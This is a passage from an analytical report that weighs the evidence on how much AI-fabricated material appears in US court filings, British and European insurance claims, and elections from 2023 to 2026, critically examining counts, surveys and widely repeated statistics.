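Judges now look for invented citations. A federal court in southern Texas issued a standing order in 2025 warning people to check AI output, and one of its judges complained of "scant resources" for finding the errors. Lawyers also have good reason to check each other's work. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that they have an ethical duty to report fictitious citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court sanctioned one side for its fake citations but refused to award legal fees to its opponent, partly because the opponent had not noticed them. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, which in at least one case found fakes that the court had not confirmed.

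All of this would push the count up. But lawyers read the cases their opponents cited long before ChatGPT, and a large number of nonexistent ones would have caused trouble. Liu and colleagues say that fabricated citations existed but were rare, and cite one from a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. They also ran their automated checker on excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. It found more than ten errors that the original lawyers had missed, but these were typos, not made-up cases. This test applies a modern detector to old documents, but it is only a partial check because appeal briefs are written more carefully than most filings.

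Charlotin's count also has some support from other sources. In early June 2026, he had 1,058 US cases. UNC Law Library found that the legal database Lexis had attached warnings about suspected AI citations to 889 decisions, and Westlaw to 797. All three counts draw on the same published opinions, so they would all miss any invented citations that judges didn't mention.

This series clearly meets two of the four signs of a causal effect. The rise followed the release of the tool, and it added to the total because AI was not replacing an established practice of inventing cases. Detection has certainly changed, but that can't plausibly explain a jump from isolated examples to hundreds of decisions a quarter. The evidence that AI caused this rise is therefore strong, unlike the evidence for fake exhibits. But the series provides little evidence about forgers, because the tool produced most of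 these falsehoods without anyone asking for them.

### The missing denominator

The only rough rate comes from Clio, which counted 955 documented US cases with AI-invented citations among about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio notes that courts miss some fakes and that the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Many lawsuits also end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law, so the rate among briefs must be higher.

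Researchers at Stanford have begun to estimate how many filings AI helped to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that they found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. If a third of the cases in Clio's total involved AI, which is surely too high for 2023, the documented rate of invented citations would be about one in 14,000 AI-assisted cases. If courts had also documented only one in every hundred cases with invented citations, the true rate would be about one in 140. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered", but the available data aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

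Even the Stanford estimate depends heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate with filings from Charlotin's database, and measured how many complaints were more like those filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on a detector whose benchmark included no legal text.

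Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of fakes that courts caught, but not the denominator needed to calculate a rate. It would be better to check every citation in a random sample of filings against a full legal database. Software couldn't yet do this alone. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent built on GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors they had planted in briefs, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were fine. That share would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are much rarer.

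## Insurance fraud statistics, counts of claim images and surveys of insurers

No insurer seems to have published the share of its claim evidence that is fake. Insurers should be better placed than courts to measure this, because they know how many claims they receive and keep the photos, invoices and receipts that customers send. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) describes a search of fraud reporting in 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia, which found no dataset from any insurer, regulator or trade association that measures how many claim photos are AI-made or altered. VentaVid sells technology for verifying digital evidence and would benefit from an alarming number, so its report that it found no such dataset is fairly credible. Some insurers may have measured the share privately.

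Most published figures are yearly totals of detected fraud. Some go back well before 2022, so they can show whether detected fraud jumped when cheap generative AI arrived. They can't show how many claims relied on fabricated evidence, because much insurance fraud doesn't involve any. If two drivers crash on purpose, for example, the photos of their dented cars are genuine.

### British fraud totals since 2019

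The Association of British Insurers (ABI) counts a claim as fraudulent if the insurer concluded that it was probably fraudulent and there was a concrete outcome, such as a refusal, a stopped payment, a confession or a prosecution. The ABI values these claims at the amount the claimants asked for, which can be far more than the insurer would have paid.

The first three rows of the table below come from Claims Magazine's *Fraudulent claims increased last year, says ABI* (2020), Scottish Financial News' *ABI* and Insurance Times. The other rows come from the ABI's releases, and Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reprints the latest one.

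| Year | Fraudulent claims detected | Amount claimed | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 107,000 | £1.2 billion | £11,400 |
| 2020 | 96,000 | £1.1 billion | £12,000 |
| 2021 | 89,000 | £1.1 billion | £12,283 |
| 2022 | 72,600 | £1.1 billion | £15,000, later £14,600 |
| 2023 | 84,400, later 88,100 | £1.1 billion, later £1.14 billion | £13,000 |
| 2024 | 98,400 or 96,500 | £1.16 billion, later £1.18 billion | About £12,000 |
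| 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |

Insurers detected 12% fewer fraudulent claims in 2025 than in 2019, though the amount claimed was 12% higher before adjusting for inflation. If cheap AI had caused a large increase in fraud, and insurers had caught a reasonable share of it, the number of detected cases should have risen well above its 2019 level.

The count rose by about a third in the two years after 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but 2022 was an unusually low year. The ABI's *Conning big* attributes much of that year's fall to a new online portal for small injury claims, which reduced the number of such claims, including fraudulent ones. The count fell again in 2025, while image generators were improving quickly.

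The ABI's revisions are about as large as the yearly changes. *Industry Detects £1 bn in fraudulent claims amid crackdown on insurance fraud* gives 84,400 cases for 2023, but *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*, released a year later, gives 88,100 for the same year. The later release also gives 98,400 for 2024. The 2.7% fall reported for 2025 implies a 2024 figure of about 96,500, the number Insurance News gives. If the ABI later raises its 2025 count by as much as it raised the 2023 count, the fall will become a small rise.

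The number of detected frauds also depends on how many claims people make. In 2020 detected frauds fell by 10% but made up a slightly larger share of all claims, because people made fewer claims. The ABI's later releases don't include this share, so changes in the number of claims could explain part of any change in detected frauds since then.

Property claims are a better place to look for the effect of AI than the total for all insurance, since they depend heavily on photos and receipts. In 2019 insurers detected 27,000 fraudulent property claims worth £124 million, or about £4,600 each. In 2025 they detected 17,700 worth £201 million, a record average of £11,400. This is the opposite of what the cost-benefit model described earlier predicts, which is that cheaper tools mostly add small fraudulent claims, raising the number and lowering the average. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits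 £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, interprets the higher average across all types of insurance as a sign that fraudsters are seeking larger sums.

But the insurers' records may be worst where the model predicts the most new forgery. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* reports that lower-value claims are often processed with little human review, and that fraudsters know the thresholds. Many successful £400 fakes could therefore be almost entirely missing from the ABI's figures.

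Travel is the one type of insurance that fits the prediction well. Detected cases rose 85% in 2025, to 4,500, while their total value rose only 16%, to £8.6 million, so the average case fell from about £3,000 to about £1,900. Travel claims usually rely on receipts and medical or cancellation documents, which AI can produce easily. Aviva (2026) also reports more travel fraud, including cases where customers sent in documents after the event that failed close checks. But neither Aviva nor the ABI says that AI made those documents. Travel is also only about 5% of all detected cases, and one large insurer checking travel claims more carefully could produce the same jump.

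The ABI has not measured how much of this fraud involves AI. Mark Allen, its head of fraud, said in the release for 2024 that fraudsters were taking more sophisticated approaches "aided by AI", and the ABI warned in its release for 2025 that they will look for ways to exploit it. The ABI does count fraud by type, and an AI-edited photo of damage would most naturally belong under exaggerated loss, the largest type. Insurers detected 25,700 cases of exaggerated loss in 2023 and 26,900 in 2025, a rise of 5%. Staged or contrived incidents and losses rose 30% in 2025 alone, to about 5,600. Some of those may involve fake photos, but many involve real cars.

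### What individual insurers report

Several large British insurers reported record or sharply higher fraud totals for 2025. Newspapers often connected these totals with AI, but the insurers mostly gave other reasons in their own breakdowns.

Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 suspected fraud cases in 2025 and prevented losses of almost £174 million, up from £157 million in 2024. Its count includes suspicions and false applications for cover, so it isn't comparable with the ABI's. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports increases in two types of fraud that involve real crashes: staged accidents rose 84%, and contrived accidents, in which the fraudster engineers a collision with an innocent driver, rose 61%.

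Half-year figures can also be misleading. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) reports that Allianz UK uncovered £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025, up 34% on a year earlier. If that figure covers the same business as the annual figures, the company uncovered about £81 million in the second half, down from £88 million in the second half of 2024.

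Aviva's total is harder to interpret because the company acquired Direct Line. It detected more than 9,250 fraud cases worth £120 million in 2022, according to Insurance Age's *Aviva uncovered £120m of fraudulent claims in 2022*, and more than 18,400 worth £233 million in 2025. The 2025 figures include Direct Line's brands, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026), so most of the apparent doubling could come from adding another insurer's customers.

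Aviva says more claims now come with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but it gives no number. *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* (Recamara) reports that the value of motor fraud rose 39%, liability fraud 32% and home insurance fraud 15%. Fake photos of broken televisions or flooded rooms would be most useful in home insurance claims, yet the 15% rise is smaller than the 45% rise in Aviva's home insurance fraud that Insurance Times (2022) reported for 2021, before image generators were cheap or good. Fraudulent claims then were usually for phones, laptops, televisions and jewellery, and averaged £3,645.

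Motor fraud had also started to change before AI could have had much effect. Injury claims still made up 48% of Aviva's fraud cases in 2022, but that year it saw signs that organised whiplash fraudsters were moving into the repair and replacement of damaged vehicles. Small injury claims were falling because of the new portal. Photos matter more in vehicle damage claims than in whiplash claims, so insurers would have seen more doctored photos after this move even if editing software had stayed the same.

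Admiral's fraud total rose 71%, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. Zurich UK uncovered a record £109.3 million across 4,359 fraudulent claims in twelve months (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*). The average was about £25,000 per claim, so Zurich's record depends much more on large claims than on small ones.

### Dutch, Italian, German and Swedish figures

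Other countries' totals are no more helpful for judging AI's effect, and they measure such different things that ranking them would be misleading. VentaVid collected the following figures from trade associations and regulators.

| Country | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9,070 cases, €95.6 million (2024) | Frauds that an investigation established, including lies on applications; the money is payouts prevented |
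| Italy | 613,728 claims (2024) | Motor liability claims with at least one warning sign from an official list |
| Germany | More than €6 billion (2024) | An estimate of total losses to fraud |
| Sweden | 14,182 investigations, SEK 948 million (2025) | Payouts that insurers denied after investigating |

None of the four figures separates out AI-made evidence.

The Dutch series is the most useful because it covers a decade. Insurers prevented €98.8 million of wrongful payouts in 2014 and €95.6 million in 2024, and the total stayed between €80 million and roughly €100 million in the intervening years. It has risen since 2022, when it was €80 million. The Dutch association correctly called the 2024 figure the highest in five years, but the increase only returned the total to its 2019 level.

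The Dutch case numbers vary for reasons that have little to do with forgery. They nearly doubled in 2019, to 22,376, because insurers recorded many more customers who had withheld information when they applied for cover. They fell in 2023, partly because the association changed how it registered cases. Only a very large change in AI use would be noticeable among changes like these.

Measured fraud rates depend heavily on which stage of the claims process is counted. In 2024 Italian insurers received about 2.5 million motor liability claims, and nearly a quarter carried a warning sign. The insurers looked further into 292,170 of them and filed 2,938 criminal complaints. Courts recorded 29 convictions that year, some for older claims. German insurers class about 10% of claims as dubious and confirm fraud in 2.7%, while Dutch insurers proved fraud in about one claim in 1,042 in 2022. The Dutch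 and Italian figures don't show that fraud is rarer in the Netherlands, because the Dutch figure counts only proven fraud, while the Italian warning signs are meant to flag too many claims so that somebody can check them.

### Claim images that somebody has counted

The largest published count of claim photos comes from the anti-fraud company Verisk. In 2023 it examined 768,000 images from a database shared by several insurers and found that 1,967 of them (0.26%) appeared in more than one claim. These duplicates were linked to 1,475 claims on which insurers had paid about $5.3 million, or roughly $3,600 each. One photo appeared in 44 claims.

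The study counted reused photos, a conventional kind of fake, and did not look for AI-made or edited ones. Verisk did not explain how it chose the images, and nobody else has repeated the count. The 0.26% is therefore a rough minimum for photo reuse in one American dataset, and it does not measure how common newer kinds of fakes are. Some of the duplicates may have innocent explanations.

Verisk's product page now gives different rates for its whole network: five images in 1,000 are duplicates, one in 5,000 comes from the internet, and one in 100 has suspicious metadata, the hidden information about when, where and on what device someone took a picture. The duplicate rate is about twice the 2023 rate, but the 2023 rate came from a sample, which alone could explain the difference. Suspicious metadata doesn't prove forgery, because ordinary handling can strip or change it.

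Duplicates would also be a bad way to track AI fraud, because a newly generated picture of a cracked windscreen has no match in the database. If fraudsters switched from reused photos to generated ones, the duplicate rate would fall even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

Sweden has a better but much less detailed baseline. Its insurers reviewed the claims they rejected in 2022 and found that 5% involved manipulated attachments, such as receipts and images "where the date and place had been changed". Many of the pictures showed real damage but misrepresented when or where it happened. Image generators were only starting to reach the public in 2022, so almost all of these attachments were presumably faked without them.

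The 5% is a share of rejected claims, not of all claims. If insurers rejected, for illustration, one claim in 50, detected manipulated attachments would have appeared in one claim in 1,000. If Swedish insurers repeated the exercise on their 2026 rejections, a share of 15% or 20% would be the best evidence so far that fabrication had increased in insurance, though they would have to allow for checking attachments more closely now than in 2022.

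The number of claim photos has grown for reasons unrelated to AI. By 2017 the American insurer Allstate was assessing about half of all drivable damaged cars from customers' pictures and had replaced more than 500 field adjusters. An appraiser can visit three or four cars a day but assess 15 to 20 from photos. In 2025 photo estimates covered 26.4% of repairable motor claims in the United States, and 49% of property claimants in a 2026 survey had sent their pictures digitally. An adjuster standing next to a car can see that the dent exists and is on that car, and an insurer that stops sending adjusters loses this check. Fake photos would probably have increased even if Photoshop were the only tool available.

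### Fakes that insurers have described

Allianz UK (2026) has published the most detailed set of AI cases. In the largest, a customer claimed £80,000, saying a burst pipe had flooded a kitchen. Allianz found that the kitchen had never flooded, the repair invoices were fake and the property had already needed major renovation. Its staff looked more closely at the photo and noticed inconsistent ripples in the water and reflections that did not match the cupboards. The suspicion seems to have started with the invoices, so a customer with better paperwork might have got further, though few insurers would pay £80,000 without an inspection.

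Another fraudster took a picture of a Mercedes for sale online. The claimed accident was staged with a similar Mercedes, and the fraudster used AI to put the first car's number plate on the second. Allianz noticed that the cars were different models. AI replaced an existing method here. In 2024, Zurich UK's head of claims fraud had described almost the same trick, in which fraudsters took pictures of written-off cars from salvage websites and edited in another registration number. In a third case, an applicant for car insurance uploaded an AI-made photo of a driving licence in a stolen identity.

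The most quoted case is probably weaker evidence of AI use than it now looks. Fraudsters copied a photo of a van from a tradesman's social media page, added a crack to the bumper and submitted it with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. In June 2026, Allianz UK said they added the crack "through AI photo editing". But Allianz had told what appears to be the same story in 2024, with the same van, bumper and invoice, and called it "photo editing". It discussed AI separately in that release, as another emerging problem. Allianz may have since learned more about the tool, or the term "AI" may have come to cover ordinary editing software. Other conventional fakes could have been relabelled in the same way, which would make AI fraud appear to grow even if forgery had not increased.

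Insurers elsewhere have described fully generated pictures. The Norwegian insurer Fremtind caught a photo of a pair of glasses with three arms, Belgian insurers received a picture of water damage in a room with an extra window, and a German pet insurer received AI-made X-rays. These cases show that some customers submit generated images. However, the insurers caught all of these fakes, two of them because the picture was absurd, and they could not have publicised a fake good enough to fool them.

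Earlier fraudsters deceived insurers for a time without AI, though it would have made their false documents quicker to produce. The ABI's examples from 2022 include a worker at a veterinary practice who altered real clients' invoices and used them to claim more than £37,000 from six insurers. She made 18 claims over four years, and most of the animals she claimed for did not exist. Another claimant went to prison after claiming £24,000 with receipts for medical treatment that never took place.

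### What claims managers believe

The most quoted evidence that AI is already driving insurance fraud is an opinion survey. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 American claims professionals, all managers or above, in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 98% agreed that AI-powered editing tools were fuelling a rise in digital media fraud, and 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents.

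Neither answer is a measurement. The first question asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and agreeing is easy when the claim is plausible and widely discussed in the trade. The second counts anyone who has seen a single altered document of any kind, even a crudely edited receipt, and a senior claims manager has probably seen one. Verisk calls the respondents "insurers", but they are individual employees, and several may work for the same company.

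Verisk also sells fraud-detection tools to companies like the ones it surveyed, and it does not describe how it chose the respondents. These are reasons to be careful with the 98% figure, although the managers may well be right.

Two thirds of the managers also thought that digital media fraud often or very often goes undetected. Only 32% felt very confident about spotting deepfakes, compared with 58% for edits to real photos or videos. Detection software missed too many fakes according to 38%, and raised too many false alarms according to 35%. If much of this fraud goes undetected, the managers cannot know from experience how fast it is growing.

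Some of the altered photos and documents the managers see may not be fraud in the ordinary sense. More than half of the managers believed that at least half of the customers who alter photos or documents don't realise that this may count as fraud. Under this report's definition, an altered photo is fabricated evidence only if somebody means to deceive. In the Verisk consumer survey described earlier, 39% thought it acceptable to crop out unrelated background and 41% to repair a blurry photo, which is mostly harmless. But 15% accepted editing a photo to exaggerate damage, 13% accepted creating one of damage that never happened, and 11% accepted changing the amount on an invoice or receipt.

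The changes insurers reported in their own behaviour are more informative. All the managers said their companies had responded to digital media fraud in the past year. Just under half had carried out internal audits, 47% had invested in detection technology, and 54% had increased training. Because more people are now looking for AI fakes, American insurers will probably report more of them over the next few years, even if fraudsters do not submit more.

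When asked how often people use AI editing tools to manipulate documents for insurance claims, 29% of consumers surveyed chose "very often", which the questionnaire defined as more than half of the time. Another 33% chose a range from 21% to 50%. No insurer has reported rates close to these.

### Where three popular figures came from

A guess of about the same size nevertheless circulates in the industry as a statistic. Anderson (2026) writes in *Combating AI-Generated Media Fraud in Insurance Claims*, a blog post for the software company Guidewire, that 20 to 30% of insurance claims "may now include altered images, fabricated documents, or synthetic medical reports", and attributes the claim to the fraud-detection company Shift Technology. VentaVid traced the figure through this post and another software vendor's to the same Shift publication, which is no longer available, and found no sample,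 period or definition of "altered".

The claim is hedged with "may" and combines three kinds of item, one of which, "altered images", could include a photo that a customer brightened. With a definition that loose, 20 to 30% might be true, but it is very hard to believe as an estimate of fabricated evidence. It would mean that two or three times as many claims contain a fake as German insurers regard as dubious for any reason, including staged accidents and exaggerated injuries, which need no fake item. Fakes good enough to arouse no suspicion could explain part of that gap, but for the estimate to hold they would have to outnumber all the claims that insurers do find dubious.

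The 300% figure comes from Allianz's British personal insurance business, which announced in April 2024 that cases where people used apps to distort real images, videos and documents had risen by that much "from 2022 and into 2023". DESIblitz gives the periods as 2021-22 and 2022-23. Most of that time falls before cheap AI image editing was widely available, and Allianz was describing ordinary editing apps. The same announcement introduced a partnership with Clearspeed, which sells voice analysis for catching fraud. Clearspeed's site carries a copy of Falk's (2024) article in *FF News*.

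Allianz gave no case numbers, so the 300% rise it reported could mean an increase from five cases to 20 or from 500 to 2,000. It said the practice had the signs of "becoming" the latest big scam, which suggests that it was not yet a big one.

Later versions lost these details one by one, until a statistic about phone apps became one about AI. PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024) described a rise in altered images of cars and attributed it to both Allianz and Zurich, although Zurich had only said that it was seeing more such claims. GB News' *Car insurance prices could rise amid epidemic of drivers using AI technology* kept the reference to apps but put it under a headline about AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Deepfakes put insurers in deep water*, written for actuaries, reported a 300% increase in "doctored claims photos" between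 2022 and 2023. VentaVid found the figure in circulation as a 300% rise in deepfake claims.

The third figure is an estimate that AI-enhanced insurance fraud cases in the United States rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. Insurance Thought Leadership attributes it to Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, but does not say how Gen Re made the estimate or what makes a case "AI-enhanced". Insurance Business' *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*, which reports on a Gen Re article, mostly describes what criminals can now do, such as producing up to 20,000 fake identity documents at a time and selling them for as little as $5 each. That capacity doesn't show how many of the documents were ever used in claims.

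No obvious American dataset could have supplied the 80,000 figure. The best-known US total, $308.6 billion a year from the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, was calculated by applying percentages to losses. The percentage for property and casualty insurance, around 10%, goes back to interviews with claims adjusters in the late 1980s, and the Coalition concedes that the institute behind them never specified how it arrived at the figure. Since nobody has counted the total, an estimate of the AI-assisted part needs a better explanation than most.

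Eighty thousand cases in 2025 would not be absurd for a country that size, given that British insurers detect more than 90,000 frauds of all kinds in a year. The 2022 starting figure is harder to explain, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November and image generators had reached the public only a few months before. If the figure was close to 20,000, either "AI-enhanced" covers the ordinary editing apps that Allianz was describing, or Gen Re's growth rate starts from more cases than generative AI could plausibly have produced.

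## Catalogues of AI-made content in elections

Unlike insurers, people who study elections began counting AI fakes early. More than 60 countries held national votes in 2024, and many people expected a large number of deepfakes, so newsrooms, universities and think tanks started public lists of AI-made political content. The lists turned out to be short, and they are easy to misread because most include cartoons and translated speeches but leave out fakes made without AI.

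### What the 2024 lists contained

WIRED magazine kept a worldwide list of known cases in which people used AI to make political content for the year's elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, judged whether each of the 78 entries involved an intent to deceive. They counted a clip of a candidate saying something he never said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter, or a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI.

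They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, typed messages at meetings and had software read them out in a clone of his voice. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The other 35, drawn from around the world in a year of elections, were attempts to deceive people about politics.

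For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates were never more than a few hundred dollars. Donald Trump, for example, shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were wearing "Swifties for Trump" shirts. Anyone could have pasted the endorsement onto an existing photo of Swift or handed out free shirts at a rally, and two of the pictures he shared were real photos of a supporter.

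The estimate is persuasive for campaigns, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars. It is weaker for individual supporters, who might make a fake for $1 but not for $300. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding a voice actor who will impersonate a president and keep it secret. And it covers only fakes that were possible with 2024 tools, mostly still images, audio and short clips. A convincing minute of video showing a candidate in an invented scene would have been much harder to make without AI for $300.

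WIRED's list can't show how common AI was among election falsehoods, because it includes only AI content. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people to check what they read, recorded falsehoods about the 2024 US election whether or not they were made with AI. About 6% of nearly 1,000 examples involved generative AI, and conventional fakes were seven times as common as AI ones. One conventional fake used actors to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Another slowed down her speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, one fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many conventional fakes as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

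The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no clear evidence that AI had changed an election result. Because it counted only viral items, it would have missed anything shared only in private chat groups.

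Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database has the opposite bias. Satire was its largest group, according to Tuquero, and the database accepts some cruder fakes alongside the AI-made ones, so its total includes items that are not deceptions and some that are not AI content. The researchers label each item using categories from political science and misinformation research.

| List | What it collected | What it found |
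|---|---|---|
| WIRED, coded by Kapoor and Narayanan | Known AI use in elections worldwide, 2024 | 78 cases, 39 of them deceptive |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to 2024 elections worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 entries |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI items in British, French and EU elections | 27 items |
| News Literacy Project | Falsehoods of every kind about the 2024 US election | About 6% involved AI |
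| Purdue University | Political deepfakes and some cruder fakes | Satire the largest group |

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their small number could mean either that election deepfakes were rare or that their list had many gaps. They find the German Marshall Fund's similar total somewhat reassuring, but both lists presumably relied heavily on press reports and so would tend to miss the same fakes. The News Literacy Project's 6% is better evidence, because a fact-checker who overlooks obscure falsehoods will overlook conventional ones as well as AI-made ones. That figure would still be too low if AI fakes were harder to recognise than conventional ones.

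### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered phone calls and heard a voice like Joe Biden's. The voice used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

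The consultant behind the call, Steve Kramer, had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer had paid the magician, Paul Carpenter, to produce the audio, and Carpenter cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software. A Texas company placed the calls, and a phone carrier, Lingo Telecom, put them on the network. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

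The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within weeks. It later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the caller's number, which would have been just as illegal if a human impressionist had read the script. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date, and that he wanted to warn the country about AI. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

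The robocall is clearly fabricated evidence, since its maker presented the voice as Biden's and meant people to believe it. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that every voter heard the same recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it. Using AI meant Kramer didn't have to find one. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and there is no good estimate of how many people stayed home because of the call.

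### The fake recording before Slovakia's vote

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on September 30, 2023. Two days earlier, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation never happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that the recording was made with AI.

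The deepfake audio was hard to rebut because Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the election in the 48 hours before polls open. At the time, Facebook's rule against manipulated media covered video but not audio. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Many foreign commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake.

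That claim rests almost entirely on the order of events. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead, so the result was a surprise, and the recording seemed to explain it. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so they would already have reflected any votes the recording changed two days earlier. The gap between the exit polls and the count must have another cause.

The margin was also large for a single clip to produce. Smer won about 23% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia about 18%, a difference of roughly 148,000 votes out of just under three million. To cost Šimečka first place, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters from his party to Fico's, or keep about 148,000 of his supporters at home. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who re-examined the case in 2024, argued that Slovak voters were already unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation,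 and that the politicians who spread the recording also mattered.

Progressive Slovakia may still have lost some votes because of the recording, but nobody ran a survey that could have measured how many, and a last-minute fake leaves almost no time to run one. The case does establish that someone used a fake recording when it was hardest to answer, whereas the defendants in *Mendones* had months to object.

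### Canada, Ireland and the American races of 2025

The best measurement from 2025 comes from Canada's federal election. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images in 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and classified 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes. This is much better than a list of news stories because it gives deepfakes as a share of all election-related images in the sample and doesn't depend on journalists noticing them.

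Most of the AI-made images were harmless or not political, and the harmful ones accounted for only 0.1% of all views on X, so the 5.9% is not a rate of deception. Detector errors also matter when so few images are AI-made. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine images, for example, about a third of the 5.9% would be false alarms. More worryingly, realistic fabricated images drew more engagement than obvious ones, though they were rarer. Better tools would presumably make more of the images realistic.

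Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin imitating the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. It was as clear a deception as the robocall. Connolly condemned it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. A false withdrawal can work without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate, but it is easy to refute because she only has to say that she is still running.

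American campaigns mostly used AI openly that year. In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she turned down his invitations, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). It was clear that Hashmi herself was not taking part. Reid lost, as did Andrew Cuomo, who posted a deepfake ad attacking his opponent in the New York mayoral race and soon deleted it.

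### How much campaign material AI produces

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates in American elections from 2023 to 2025. They ran detection software on the images and on samples of the English text, using 60% of the text on each web page and leaving out very short passages. The software classed 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-made.

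These figures cover AI content of every kind, including a candidate's biography that a chatbot helped to write. The image figure is also less reliable than its sample size suggests. The researchers tested their image detector, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images (a third) and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 others (roughly one in ten).

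If the detector had made false alarms on the campaigns' images at the same rate as on the test images, it would have flagged about 10% of them even if none were AI-made. It flagged only 6.1%, so its false-alarm rate on the campaign images must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much. The true share of AI-made images could be close to zero. If there were no false alarms and the detector still missed a third of the AI-made images, the share would be about 9%.

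Detectable AI content increased significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures, though not between 2023 and 2024. This trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a steady rate of false alarms would not produce a rise. Challengers used more detectable AI content than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower.

Campaigns rarely disclosed their use of AI. Their websites contained only one AI disclosure in total, and none of the 505 X posts with images flagged by the detector had a label from the candidate or the platform, though some of those images were presumably genuine and needed none. State AI laws made little difference overall. Federal candidates in states with such laws used slightly less AI, but candidates for state and local office did not. Most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so an unlabelled AI picture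 of a flag would not violate them.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The largest change between 2024 and 2026 was in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. By mid-October 2026, it had found 220 such ads and $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the November 3 vote, total spending was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

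| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican or conservative share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | No figure |
| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
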